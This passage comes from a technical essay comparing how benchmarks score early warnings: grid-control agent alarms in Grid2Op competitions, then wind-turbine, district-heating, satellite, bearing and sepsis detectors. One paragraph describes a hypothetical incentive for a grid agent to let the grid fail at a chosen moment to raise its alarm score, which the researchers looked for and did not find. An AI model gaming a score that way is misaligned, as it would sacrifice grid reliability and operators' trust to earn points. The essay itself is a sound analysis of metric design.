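All nine match the quadratic formula, and only the two alarms at exactly 35 minutes match the linear one. The competition ran on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator, whose *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* contains the same quadratic curve. That code calculates a reward for training agents and isn't an exact copy of the competition's score. For example, it halves the reward for a wrong region, whereas the competition took off a third. The linear formula is probably a mistake in the paper. It remains in the journal version, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) published under the same title.

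If the quadratic formula is right, only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for its region. Picking one of three regions at random would be right about three times in nine, so the agents did no better than guessing. One possible reason is that they often named several regions at once, which earns no bonus in the Grid2Op code even if one of the regions is correct.

### A five-minute difference worth 224 points

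The curve is smooth within the window, but the −200 penalty makes the score drop abruptly at each end. An alarm for the right region earns 36 points if it is raised 15 minutes before the blackout. If it is raised ten minutes before, its time score is zero, and both the Grid2Op code and the published results count this as no valid alarm.

In a scenario called feb40_1, both leading agents sent an alarm at step 20. Xd_silly lost the grid at step 22 and scored −200 points, while SupremaciaChina lost it at step 23 and scored 24. Either agent would have warned an operator at the same moment, so the 224-point difference came entirely from the grid staying up five minutes longer.

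Keeping the grid running longer can also lower the score. In another scenario, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count. If it had lost the grid 20 minutes sooner, the same alarm would have earned at least 24 points instead of −200. In principle, an agent that has already sent an alarm could therefore raise its score by letting the grid fail at the right moment. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the failed scenarios and found none.

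### The two leaders

Xd_silly won the competition, and SupremaciaChina came second. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid, including blackouts, made up the other 70%.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
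| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Operation score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The alarm scores in this table come from the leaderboard and differ slightly from the paper's results for individual scenarios, which average 55.4 for Xd_silly and 41.1 for SupremaciaChina. Marot and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Xd_silly scores higher in both sets of results.

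Xd_silly uses a neural network to predict how its actions will affect the load on each line, and searches for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. It sends an alarm only if it finds none. SupremaciaChina checks for overloaded and disconnected lines rather than planning ahead, and also uses a trained model to estimate whether an alarm would be appropriate. Marot and colleagues describe it as quick to react to any overload, which is why it ran short of attention more often.

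The difference mattered in the scenario where SupremaciaChina's last alarm came 75 minutes early, because it had no budget left for another when the blackout was close. Xd_silly got past the same crisis with four actions and lost the grid only 95 minutes before the end of the week. It still had enough budget to send an alarm 20 minutes ahead, but for the wrong region.

Both agents did much better than chance. An alarm earns points if it comes 15 to 55 minutes before the blackout, a window of nine time steps. An agent that sent 1.5 alarms a day at random times would give a valid warning before about 5% of blackouts, compared with 63% and 50% for the leaders.

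A well-timed alarm didn't always reflect a good forecast, though. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout, but they had run out of budget and would probably have sent another if they could. Marot and colleagues had at first taken the timing as a sign of fairly long-range planning. An agent with a full budget can also score without a precise forecast. If it sends three alarms 45 minutes apart, it earns points for any blackout from 15 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes after the first one.

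### Attacks that leave no time to warn

The two agents had 16 blackouts between them and sent an alarm before every one. Seven of these alarms were invalid. One was the alarm sent 75 minutes ahead, and the other six came exactly ten minutes before the blackout, which was one step too late.

According to Marot and colleagues, these late alarms often followed a strong attack on a high-voltage line. The timing fits the simulation's rules. In a talk on AI assistants for grid operators, Marot (2022) says an agent has two steps to deal with an overload. If an attack causes an overload that the agent can't relieve, the blackout can follow ten minutes later, so an agent that sends an alarm immediately can still receive −200 points.

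The grid simulation made for the 2022 competition had a more extreme case. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, studied 39,635 failures in it and traced 4,057 of them to attacks on one line. Losing that line always caused a blackout in fewer than three steps, whatever the agent did. Under the 2021 rules, no alarm sent after such an attack could be valid, so an agent would have to send its alarm before the attack, when nothing was wrong yet.

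### Better control makes failures harder to predict

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on two agents. One did nothing to control the grid, and the other, which they call the expert, simulated many possible actions and chose the best. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios, so there were 24 blackouts to warn of for each agent.

The first rule sends an alarm when a line is disconnected and another is overloaded. The second rule also simulates the loss of each line the opponent can attack, and sends an alarm if any of these losses would cause a severe overload.

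| Alarm rule | Valid warnings, passive agent | Valid warnings, expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current overloads | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Current overloads and simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Both rules gave more valid warnings for the passive agent. With so few scenarios, the difference between 14 and 10 could easily be chance, but the difference between 21 and 13 is less likely to be.

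When nobody is controlling the grid, an overload with a line already out almost always leads to a blackout, so the first rule is nearly always right. The expert can fix some of these overloads, but the rule still sends an alarm for each one. This uses up the budget, and the agent may have no alarms left when it meets a problem it can't fix. A good controller also prevents the failures that are easy to predict, so those that remain tend to be sudden or complicated.

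Lehna and colleagues found a similar difference in their much larger collection of failures. They ran three agents 16,620 times each, one that did nothing and two skilled ones that rearranged substations to relieve overloads. The passive agent failed in 99% of runs and the skilled agents in about 70%. Disconnected lines were the main feature of 56% of the passive agent's failures but 12% of each skilled agent's. Most of the skilled agents' failures (61% and 58%) came after large changes to the grid's layout, compared with 10% of the passive agent's.

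A test with a weak controller can therefore make a detector look better than it would with a strong controller. Improving the controller can also make its alarms worse even if the alarm system is unchanged, so an engineer who upgrades a controller would need to test the alarms again.

### Forecasting the failures directly

Lehna and colleagues then trained models to predict these failures from the state of the grid. Each model predicted whether the grid would survive or was 25, 15 or 5 minutes from a blackout. The best one, which combines many small decision trees, was correct 82% of the time. It correctly predicted whether a blackout was coming at all 87% of the time, including on a separate set of scenarios from the competition's organisers.

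The model's predictions were worst 25 minutes before a blackout, when they would have been most useful. It predicted survival in 38% of those cases. Lehna and colleagues suggest that these states are hard to tell from safe ones because a sudden attack can bring down a grid that looked stable. In the 2021 competition, a warning 25 minutes ahead in the right region would have earned 84 points, but one only five minutes ahead would have been treated as no warning.

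Two features of the test make it hard to say how well the model would work in a control room. Half of the grid states in the test came from just before a blackout. That share is far smaller in normal operation, so most of the model's alarms there could be false. The researchers also counted states as safe if they were at least 30 minutes from a blackout, so a model that gave the ideal 35-minute warning could have been marked wrong.

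The type of agent was the 17th most useful of the model's thousands of inputs. The same grid state can lead to a blackout under one controller but not another, so a forecast needs to account for the controller.

### What the alarm score leaves out

A large part of the alarm score depends on survival. If an agent survives a share $p$ of the scenarios and never sends an alarm, its alarm score is

$$100p - 200(1 - p) = 300p - 200.$$

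An agent that survived 20 of the 24 scenarios without raising any alarms would score 50, close to the winner's 51.94. The top five entrants ranked in the same order on alarms as on operation, which one would expect if the alarm score mainly reflected how well an agent ran the grid.

The organisers had a good reason for this choice, since they didn't want an agent to gain by warning of a blackout it could have avoided and then letting it happen. The alarm score did separate the two leaders. Both survived 16 scenarios, so the 21-point gap between their alarm scores must come from their warnings. That gap accounts for 6.2 of the 9.8 points between their total scores.

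The only penalty for a false alarm is the budget it uses. I estimated each agent's total alarms from its average rate. Xd_silly raised about 83 alarms over about 132 simulated days, and five of them, or about one in 17, were valid warnings of a blackout. SupremaciaChina raised about 106 over about 136 days, and four of them, or about one in 26, were valid. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, because the agent was in real difficulty and then recovered. The score doesn't distinguish those alarms from useless ones.

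The budget also did little to limit alarms, at least for the winner. Xd_silly sent fewer than half of the alarms its budget allowed and rarely ran short of attention. Unused budget earned no points, so Xd_silly could have sent more alarms without lowering its score, provided it kept enough in reserve for a blackout.

Marot and colleagues designed the competition around trust, but no human operator took part. They argue that operators will trust an agent only if it performs consistently, explains itself, and doesn't bother them without good reason, and they conclude that the results validate their framework. The results show that entrants responded to the incentive to time their alarms well, but they can't show that an operator would trust Xd_silly more than SupremaciaChina, or that 35 minutes is enough to study a failing grid. The recovery rate of 1.5 alarms a day is also an assumption, not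 a measurement of anyone's attention.

### The 2023 edition: alerts before an attack

The 2022 competition was about grids with very little fossil fuel. *HUGO* (2024) says that agents earned points that year for surviving longer than an agent that did nothing, and its description of the score doesn't mention alarms. Warnings returned in 2023 in a different form, which the organisers called alerts.

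An alert refers to one particular line. By sending it, the agent predicts that it could not cope if that line failed. Grid2Op checks the prediction only if the opponent then attacks the line. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default rewards for training an agent:

| After an attack on the line | Agent had sent an alert | Agent had not sent an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout within an hour | +2 | −10 |
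| No blackout within an hour | −1 | +1 |

This solves the problem of sudden attacks, because the agent has to give its warning before the attack and can be right even if the blackout follows within minutes. It also puts an explicit price on a false alert. If the chance of a blackout after an attack is $p$, an alert is worthwhile when

$$2p - (1 - p) > -10p + (1 - p),$$

which means when $p$ is greater than 1/7. An agent trained with these rewards should therefore send an alert whenever the risk exceeds about 14%, and most of its alerts could be false without making it a bad agent.

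However, the alert reward has no attention budget and does not penalize alerts about lines that nobody attacks. An example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line at every step and sends alerts for up to 30% of them. With 20 such lines, it could send six alerts every five minutes. An operator who received each one separately would get up to 12 in ten minutes, enough to count as an alarm flood.

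The reward also no longer depends on lead time. A blackout five minutes after an attack counts the same as one 55 minutes after it, although an operator could do far more before the later one.

The scoring code from RTE (2023) gives alerts 25% of the total, the use of renewable energy 15%, and operation 60%. The winner was Artelys, a consulting and software company. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports the final scores:

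| Agent | Operation | Renewables | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

In 2021 the winner led on both operation and alarms. In 2023 the runner-up was better at operation and at using renewable energy, and Artelys won only because of its alerts. The white paper explains how the Artelys agent controls the grid but not how it decides when to send an alert, so the reason for its advantage on alerts is unclear.

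The alert score still depends partly on the controller. Artelys points out that a perfect agent should never send an alert, because it can handle the loss of any line, while a poor agent should send many. Under the default rewards, the perfect agent would earn a point for every attack without having to predict when it would fail.

### Testing with operators

More recent work has begun to include the people who would receive these warnings. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for infrastructure such as power grids and railways, has built AINETUS, a platform that combines Grid2Op with an interface for operators. AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function in the platform's AI assistant. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* says the open-source version will include tools for estimating uncertainty, which could help an agent decide when to send a warning.

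According to the summary on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project's test plan has 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures. It includes simulated cyberattacks and failures and covers operators' workload and trust. Tests like these could measure how long an operator needs to take over a failing grid and how many warnings a day are too many. The 2021 competition had to assume values for both.

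## Wind turbines and satellites: scores that combine earliness with false alarms

Unlike the grid competition, benchmarks made from recordings of real machines depend on labels, which only roughly mark when a machine began to behave abnormally. Several of them still reward early alarms and penalise false ones, but the weight given to each differs between benchmarks.

### An early proposal for streaming data

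*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) because precision and recall give no credit for early detection. NAB has 58 files with about 366,000 readings in total, and each file contains a single signal, such as a server's processor load or the temperature inside an industrial machine.

NAB places a window around each labelled anomaly, with the label at its centre. The windows in a file add up to 10% of its length. Only the first alarm in a window counts, and its reward is

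$$\sigma(y) = \frac{2}{1+e^{5y}} - 1,$$

where $y$ is its position, from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end. An alarm at the start earns 0.99, one at the label 0.85, and one halfway between the label and the end 0.55. Alarms outside the windows are false and cost points, though less if they come just after a window.

The penalty for a false alarm depends on the user. In the worked example for the standard profile, each false alarm subtracts 0.11 of a full reward, so about nine false alarms cancel one early detection. A second profile penalises false alarms more heavily, which might suit a data centre that can tolerate the occasional missed fault. A third penalises misses more heavily, as in a factory where a missed fault stops production. Lavin and Ahmad call these two profiles "somewhat arbitrary" and let users set their own weights. The final score is 0 for a detector that never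 raises an alarm and 100 for a perfect one.

| Detector | Samples flagged | Standard | Costlier false alarms | Costlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta HTM | 387 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Twitter ADVec | 612 | 47.1 | 33.6 | 53.5 |
| Etsy Skyline | 1,161 | 35.7 | 27.1 | 44.5 |
| Random | – | 16.8 | 5.8 | 25.9 |

In this comparison, the detectors rank in the same order under all three user profiles. The top-ranked detector came from Numenta, the company that built the benchmark. The random detector scored above zero because Lavin and Ahmad chose each detector's threshold to maximize its score on the full benchmark.

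Later papers criticize NAB's rules. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) argue that an earlier alarm isn't always better. Spacecraft engineers told them that operators may treat an alarm as false if they can't confirm a problem within a reasonable time. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* checks NAB against nine requirements and finds that it fully meets only one, a preference for the earlier of two otherwise equal alarms. Another requirement is that repeated alarms for the same anomaly should lower the score, but NAB ignores them.

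### CARE: four sub-scores for wind turbines

*CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents 89 years of operating data from 36 wind turbines at one onshore farm in Portugal and two offshore farms in Germany. The data form 95 records with a reading every ten minutes. Each record has a year of data for training and 4 to 98 days for testing. In 44 records, the test data include a labelled period of abnormal behaviour that ended in a fault. In the other 51, the turbine behaved normally.

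The CARE score combines four sub-scores. It leaves out samples where the turbine's own status signal already shows a problem, because the operator knows about the problem from that signal.

- Coverage measures how well the flags match the labelled period in a record with a fault. It is the F0.5 score, $1.25\,TP/(1.25\,TP + 0.25\,FN + FP)$, where $TP$, $FN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correctly flagged, missed and falsely flagged samples. A false flag therefore adds four times as much to the denominator as a miss.
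- Accuracy is the share of samples left unflagged in records without a fault.
- Reliability applies the F0.5 formula to whole records. A counter goes up by one for each flagged sample and down by one for each unflagged sample, but never below zero. The record counts as an alarm if the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours.
- Earliness is the share of the labelled period that the detector flags, with more weight on the early part. The weight is 1 in the first half and then falls steadily to 0 at the fault.

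The counter is a simple form of CUSUM. The printed algorithm updates it only when the turbine's status is abnormal, which contradicts the text and is presumably a mistake.

Gück and colleagues average Coverage, Earliness and Accuracy over the relevant records and combine the results:

$$CARE = \frac{\text{Coverage} + \text{Earliness} + \text{Reliability} + 2 \times \text{Accuracy}}{5}.$$

There are two exceptions. A detector that detects nothing scores 0, and one with an Accuracy below 0.5 gets its Accuracy as its score.

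Suppose a test has two records that each cover the six days before a fault, and two normal records of ten days each. Detector X flags every sample in the last three days before the first fault and misses the second fault. It also flags 2% of normal samples, but never enough in a row to raise an alarm.

For the first fault, X flags 432 samples and misses 432, so its Coverage is 540/(540 + 108) = 0.833. The last three days carry a third of the total weight, so its Earliness is 0.333. Both are zero for the second fault, which brings the averages down to 0.417 and 0.167. With one fault detected, one missed and no false alarm, Reliability is 1.25/1.5 = 0.833. Accuracy is 0.98, so the final score is

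$$CARE = \frac{0.417 + 0.167 + 0.833 + 1.96}{5} = 0.675.$$

That score is slightly above the best result in the paper, an autoencoder's 0.66, although X misses half of the faults. Flagging each sample at random with a 50% chance scored 0.5. An isolation forest caught many anomalies but flagged so many normal samples that it did no better than random. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both scored 0. The comparison included only two real detectors, one much more carefully tuned than the other, so it can't show whether CARE ranks good detectors sensibly.

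A detector that flags nothing scores zero only because of the special rule. The formula alone would give it 0.4, because its Accuracy is perfect. If a single correct flag is enough to avoid the rule, a detector that flags almost nothing would score about 0.4. That is lower than the score for random flagging, even though random flagging marks about 72 of a healthy turbine's 144 samples each day.

### Earliness without lead time

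CARE's Earliness can be lower for the detector that warns first. Suppose another detector flags the whole first day of a six-day period and then stops. Its counter reaches 72 after 12 hours, so it raises an alarm five and a half days before the fault, and its Earliness is 0.22. Detector X starts flagging three days before the fault and raises an alarm two and a half days before it, but its Earliness is 0.33. Earliness adds up flagged samples, so a detector can score higher by flagging for longer.

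Earliness also depends on when the labelled period starts. If experts had started it four days before X's first fault instead of six, the same flags would have scored 0.67 instead of 0.33. Gück and colleagues had to estimate these starts. For the Portuguese farm, they had only the times of the faults and looked for earlier signs in the data. For the German farms, they also had operators' feedback and service reports, but they say some problems may have begun earlier than labelled.

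The weights also depend on the length of the period. A sample flagged one day before a fault has a weight of 0.5 if the period lasts four days but only 0.05 if it lasts forty. A technician who needs a day to reach an offshore turbine would find both warnings equally useful.

### District heating, where nobody knows the onset

Some of the same researchers had to change the idea when they applied it to district heating. For *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) collected data from 93 substations, which transfer heat from a district's network to its buildings. They knew when customers had reported faults but generally not when the faults had begun.

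Coverage needs a known onset, so they dropped it. They also dropped the combined score and reported Accuracy, Reliability and Earliness separately. The new Earliness depends on the time between the alarm and the customer's report:

$$\text{Earliness} = \max\left(0,\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{t_{\text{report}} - t_{\text{alarm}}}{W}\right)\right).$$

Here $W$ is the period in which a warning is still useful, which they set to 24 hours. An alarm scores 0.5 if it comes 12 hours before the report, and 1 if it comes one day or six days before. Unlike CARE's version, this score measures the time of the first alarm.

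They tested three autoencoders on 55 faults and 65 normal periods, using a seven-day window for each. The basic version received only the substation's data. The second also received the hour and the day of the week, and the third received the day of the year as well.

| Autoencoder | Accuracy | Reliability | Faults detected | Earliness | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.98 | 0.82 | 51% | 0.39 | 2.8 days |
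| With hour and weekday | 0.98 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.54 | 3.9 days |
| With day of year as well | 0.98 | 0.86 | 75% | 0.72 | 5.1 days |

The third version has the best Reliability and Earliness, but Roelofs and colleagues recommend the second. They suspect that the third often detected a change of season rather than a fault. For one of the two makes of substation, the models had on average 310 days of training data before a fault and 704 before a normal period. A model trained on less than a year of data may have had none from the season in which the fault occurred. In one case, the third version's counter kept rising after the fault had been resolved.

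The recommended model's mean lead time of 3.9 days is not in itself evidence of a good forecast, because an alarm at a random moment in the seven days before a customer's report would come 3.5 days before the report on average. The mean also leaves out undetected faults, and counting them as zero lowers it to 2.3 days. Lead time is measured up to the customer's report, so a slow complaint lengthens it even if the heating has already failed.

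The low number of false alarms is better evidence that the model works. Its published precision and detection rate imply that it detected about 33 faults and raised three false alarms in the 65 normal weeks. But faults are much rarer in operation than in the test data, and Roelofs and colleagues warn that the Reliability score is therefore too high. At the same false alarm rate, 93 substations would produce about 220 false alarms a year. Customers report about 140 problems a year, so even if the model detected 60% of them, only about 27% of its alarms would be real. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three false alarms.

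### False alarms first: the satellite benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues avoided weights by ranking detectors on one criterion at a time. Their benchmark covers two satellite missions with 844 labelled events. Of these, 148 are anomalies, and nearly all the rest are unusual but planned events such as manoeuvres. Spacecraft engineers helped to put the criteria in order:

1. Few false alarms and many detected events
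2. The right subsystem and the right channels
3. One alarm per event
4. An alarm close to the event's start
5. The right duration, with any false detections close to real events

Evaluators move to the next criterion only if two detectors tie on the previous one. False alarms come first because they take time to resolve and discourage operators from using the system. Timing comes fourth, which fits how ground control works, since data often arrive in batches when the satellite is in contact.

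The main metric is an F0.5 score that counts events instead of samples. Ordinary event-wise precision can be perfect for a detector that is always in alarm, so the benchmark multiplies it by the share of normal time without an alarm:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \times \frac{\text{normal time without an alarm}}{\text{all normal time}}.$$

For the cyberattack detector that was almost constantly in alarm, this precision could not have exceeded 0.07.

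A separate score penalises repeated alarms. It divides the number of detected events by the number of detected events plus redundant alarms, so five alarms for one event give a score of 0.2.

The timing curve came from a survey of spacecraft engineers. If an alarm starts $x$ hours after an event begins, with negative values for early alarms, its score is

$$\text{timing}(x) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{x+\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{e} & \text{if } -\alpha < x \leq 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{x}{\beta - x}\right)^{e}} & \text{if } 0 < x < \beta, \end{cases}$$

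and zero otherwise. Here $e$ is about 2.72, and $\beta$ is the length of the event. $\alpha$ is usually the same length, but is shorter if another event began recently. For a ten-hour event, an alarm two hours late scores 0.98 and one two hours early scores 0.55. At five hours, the scores are 0.50 and 0.15.

The curve therefore scores an early alarm lower than an equally late one. That makes sense if the label is right, because there is nothing to detect before the event begins. But if the label is two hours late, a detector that responds when the event begins gets 0.55.

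These are the results for five of the 11 detectors on a six-channel subset of the first mission:

| Detector | F0.5 | Events detected | Score for avoiding repeats | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom, pruned | 0.786 | 42% | 0.875 | 0.197 |
| Fixed limits, 5 standard deviations | 0.253 | 17% | 0.035 | 0.688 |
| Telemanom | 0.178 | 89% | 0.868 | 0.428 |
| DC-VAE, 5 standard deviations | 0.075 | 34% | 0.028 | 0.803 |
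| DC-VAE, 3 standard deviations | 0.003 | 55% | 0.070 | 0.901 |

Telemanom forecasts the readings and flags large errors, and its pruned version discards the less convincing detections. The pruned version scored clearly highest on the first criterion but had the worst timing of all 11 detectors. About 86% of its correct detections began before the labelled start, partly because it smooths the forecast errors over time. DC-VAE, a neural network with a threshold set at a number of standard deviations, had the best timing when it used the lower threshold, but its F0.5 was only 0.003.

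The two criteria sometimes agreed. On a subset of the second mission, an isolation forest that scores windows of readings reached an F0.5 of 0.949 and a timing score of 0.985. Most events in that subset were sudden, planned changes that are easy to see. With all channels included, the best F0.5 fell to 0.061 on the first mission and 0.241 on the second.

Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) improved on the result for the six-channel subset in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*. Their forecasting detector reached an F0.5 of 0.927 and found 72% of events. A version small enough for a miniature satellite needed 59 KB of working memory and scored 0.888. They don't give timing scores, so it is unknown whether the alarms were also better timed. They also merge detections less than 60 seconds apart and allow some tolerance for early ones, which makes the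 comparison with the 2024 results inexact.

### LARM and ALARM: starting from requirements

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* takes another route. It first states what a metric should do in simple comparisons, such as prefer the detector with fewer false alarms when everything else is equal. None of the 37 existing metrics it examines meets all nine requirements. It then constructs one that does, called LARM:

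$$LARM = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{detected}} \frac{1+a}{2^{k}} \;-\; 2F \;-\; B.$$

$N$ is the number of anomalies, $k$ is the number of separate alarms during a detected anomaly, and $F$ is the number of false alarms. The term $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the detector flags more of the anomaly, especially its beginning. $B$ is a further penalty that grows with the length of the false alarms.

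One of the paper's examples compares two detectors with perfect precision. The second flags more of the anomaly, so it has the better F1 score, but it does so in several separate alarms. To put numbers on this, suppose an anomaly lasts ten steps. One detector flags steps 1 to 3, and the other flags steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. With the default choice of $a$, which adds $2^{-i}$ for each flagged step $i$, the results are:

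| Steps flagged | Alarms | F1 | LARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

LARM reverses the F1 ranking because each extra alarm halves the reward. An operator who has to investigate every alarm would probably prefer LARM's ranking, since both detectors give their first warning at step 1.

LARM is extremely strict about false alarms. Even perfect detection earns less than 1 point, while a single false alarm costs 2. A detector that finds every anomaly and raises one false alarm therefore scores below one that never raises an alarm, which gets 0. ALARM, the advanced version, introduces a tolerance $t$:

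$$ALARM = D + \text{mean}\left(\frac{1+a}{2^{k}}\right) - B - \frac{1}{t}\left(T + 1.5\,E + 0.5\,L\right).$$

$D$ is the number of detected anomalies. $T$ is the number of false alarms unconnected with any anomaly, $E$ is the number that begin too early and run into an anomaly, and $L$ is the number that continue after an anomaly has ended. With the default tolerance of 2, two unconnected false alarms cancel one detection.

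Both metrics treat the labels as correct. ALARM deducts more for an alarm that starts before the labelled onset (0.75 points) than for one unconnected to any labelled problem (0.5), because an operator who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the early alarm. In the wind-turbine data, some problems may have begun before their labels, so this rule would penalise a detector for detecting them promptly.

### What each score assumes

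The scores give different answers to basic questions about what an operator wants:

| Score | Price of a false alarm | Best time for an alarm | Repeated alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAB, standard | 0.11 of a detection | Before the label | Ignored |
| CARE | Depends on its length | First half of the labelled period | More flags earn more credit |
| District heating | Reported separately | At least 24 hours before the report | Ignored |
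| Satellite benchmark | Takes priority over timing | At the labelled onset | Penalised |
| ALARM | 0.5 of a detection | As soon as possible after onset | Reduce the reward |

The grid competition scored alarms differently, with full marks for an alarm 35 minutes before a blackout and no direct penalty for false alarms.

These choices can determine whether a detector scores better than one that never raises an alarm. Suppose a detector catches one anomaly at its onset and raises five brief, unconnected false alarms. NAB's standard profile gives it 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 points before rescaling, which is better than never raising an alarm. ALARM gives it about −1.3, which is worse. Neither penalty for false alarms is based on measurements of their consequences.

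The satellite benchmark's ordered list only partly avoids the problem. If detectors are ranked by F0.5 first, one that scores 0.787 beats one that scores 0.786, even if all the winner's alarms come at the last moment. Exact ties are rare, so timing will hardly ever affect the ranking. F0.5 also gives precision more weight than recall, and Kotowski and colleagues admit that this weight is hard to choose objectively.

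### Two very different detectors with the same score

Detector X has a CARE score of 0.675. On the same four records, Detector Y flags the first three days of both six-day periods before a fault. It also flags 3.4 days in a row in each ten-day normal record.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Warning before a detected fault | 2.5 days | 5.5 days |
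| Normal records with a false alarm | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Coverage | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| Earliness | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Reliability | 0.833 | 0.556 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| CARE | 0.675 | 0.675 |

Detector X misses half of the faults but raises no false alarms. Detector Y warns of every fault but also raises an alarm on every healthy turbine. The combined score doesn't help the operator choose between earlier detection and fewer false alarms.

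The tie also depends on Accuracy counting double. Y would win by 0.68 to 0.60 if Accuracy counted once, and X would win by 0.73 to 0.67 if it counted three times. Gück and colleagues suggest weighting faults by their maintenance costs, but they didn't have those costs for the German farms.

F0.5 has the same problem, although it combines only two quantities. Goetze and colleagues also tested a detector that turns telemetry into images. Making it smaller raised its F0.5 from 0.486 to 0.701 but reduced the share of events it detected from 43% to 32%. The score rose because precision increased from 50% to 99%, which outweighed the extra misses. The larger version might still be the better choice for a satellite operator who can investigate a few false alarms but must not miss a fault.

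## Bearings and sepsis: measured lead times that were not warnings

Any alarm before a failure has a lead time, even if it had nothing to do with that failure. Scores that reward early alarms can therefore reward a detector that did not respond to the coming failure. Tests on machine bearings and hospital patients show how unrelated alarms can have long lead times.

### How 20% of a lifetime became a 190-minute lead

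PRONOSTIA is a public collection of vibration recordings from bearings that ran until they failed. The first version of *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* reported a median lead of 190 minutes over 17 of these bearings. Sánchez Andreu (2026) re-examined that result and withdrew the claim that it showed early warning.

The detector learns normal vibration from an early part of each recording, called the baseline. The first version skipped the first 5% of each bearing's life and used the next 15% as the baseline, so monitoring began at 20%. The first warning came within a minute of that point for 15 of the 17 bearings, and within five minutes for the other two.

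If a bearing lasts $T$ minutes and the alarm comes $d$ minutes after the baseline ends, then

$$\text{lead} = T - (0.2\,T + d) = 0.8\,T - d.$$

With $d = 1$, bearings that last 100, 240 and 400 minutes have leads of 79, 191 and 319 minutes. The detector affects only $d$, and the bearing's lifetime determines the rest of the lead. Sánchez Andreu found a rank correlation of 1.000 between lifetime and lead, which means that ranking the bearings by lifetime gives the same order as ranking them by lead.

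Nobody could use this method on a running machine, because the 20% point is unknown until the bearing fails. An alarm that early is also probably false, but PRONOSTIA has no record of when damage began to confirm this.

Lifetime and lead can also be highly correlated without this mistake, because long-lived bearings may wear out more slowly, which would give a good detector more time to warn. Here, the mistake shows in the timing of the alarms, which came at almost the same fraction of every bearing's life.

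### The same bearings with fixed times

Sánchez Andreu then retested nine of the bearings with a baseline set by elapsed time, without using the date of failure. A detector succeeded if it raised no false alarm in an early check period and later raised a persistent alarm. For comparison, a second detector used ten standard vibration measures, such as overall strength and the sharpness of the peaks.

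| | Neural network | Ten vibration measures |
|---|---|---|
| Successful warnings | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Bearings with an early false alarm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Median lead of successful warnings | 1.5 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Median rank correlation of score with time | 0.471 | 0.969 |

The network did much worse with a stricter baseline taken from other recordings, raising early false alarms on eight of the nine bearings and giving only one successful warning.

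AUROC would have been a poor guide to these leads. On one recording from another bearing collection, a network from the same project had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.849 for the ten measures. The audit found that this network had probably never been trained, because of a mistake in loading its weights. The two collections differ, so this isn't a direct test of AUROC, but a developer who relied on the AUROCs from that recording would have chosen the detector with the 1.5-minute lead.

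The 74-minute lead also calls for caution, because a score with a correlation of 0.969 with time may partly reflect elapsed time rather than wear, like some scores in the lunar-lander tests.

### Sepsis alarms after treatment had begun

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital-software company Epic Systems, estimates each patient's risk from the electronic health record. It was trained on past cases of sepsis, so it isn't a novelty detector. But hospitals record when staff order tests and drugs, so researchers can check whether the model's alarms came before the staff acted.

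*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Yet it flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Flagging 18% of patients at random would have missed 82% of the cases.

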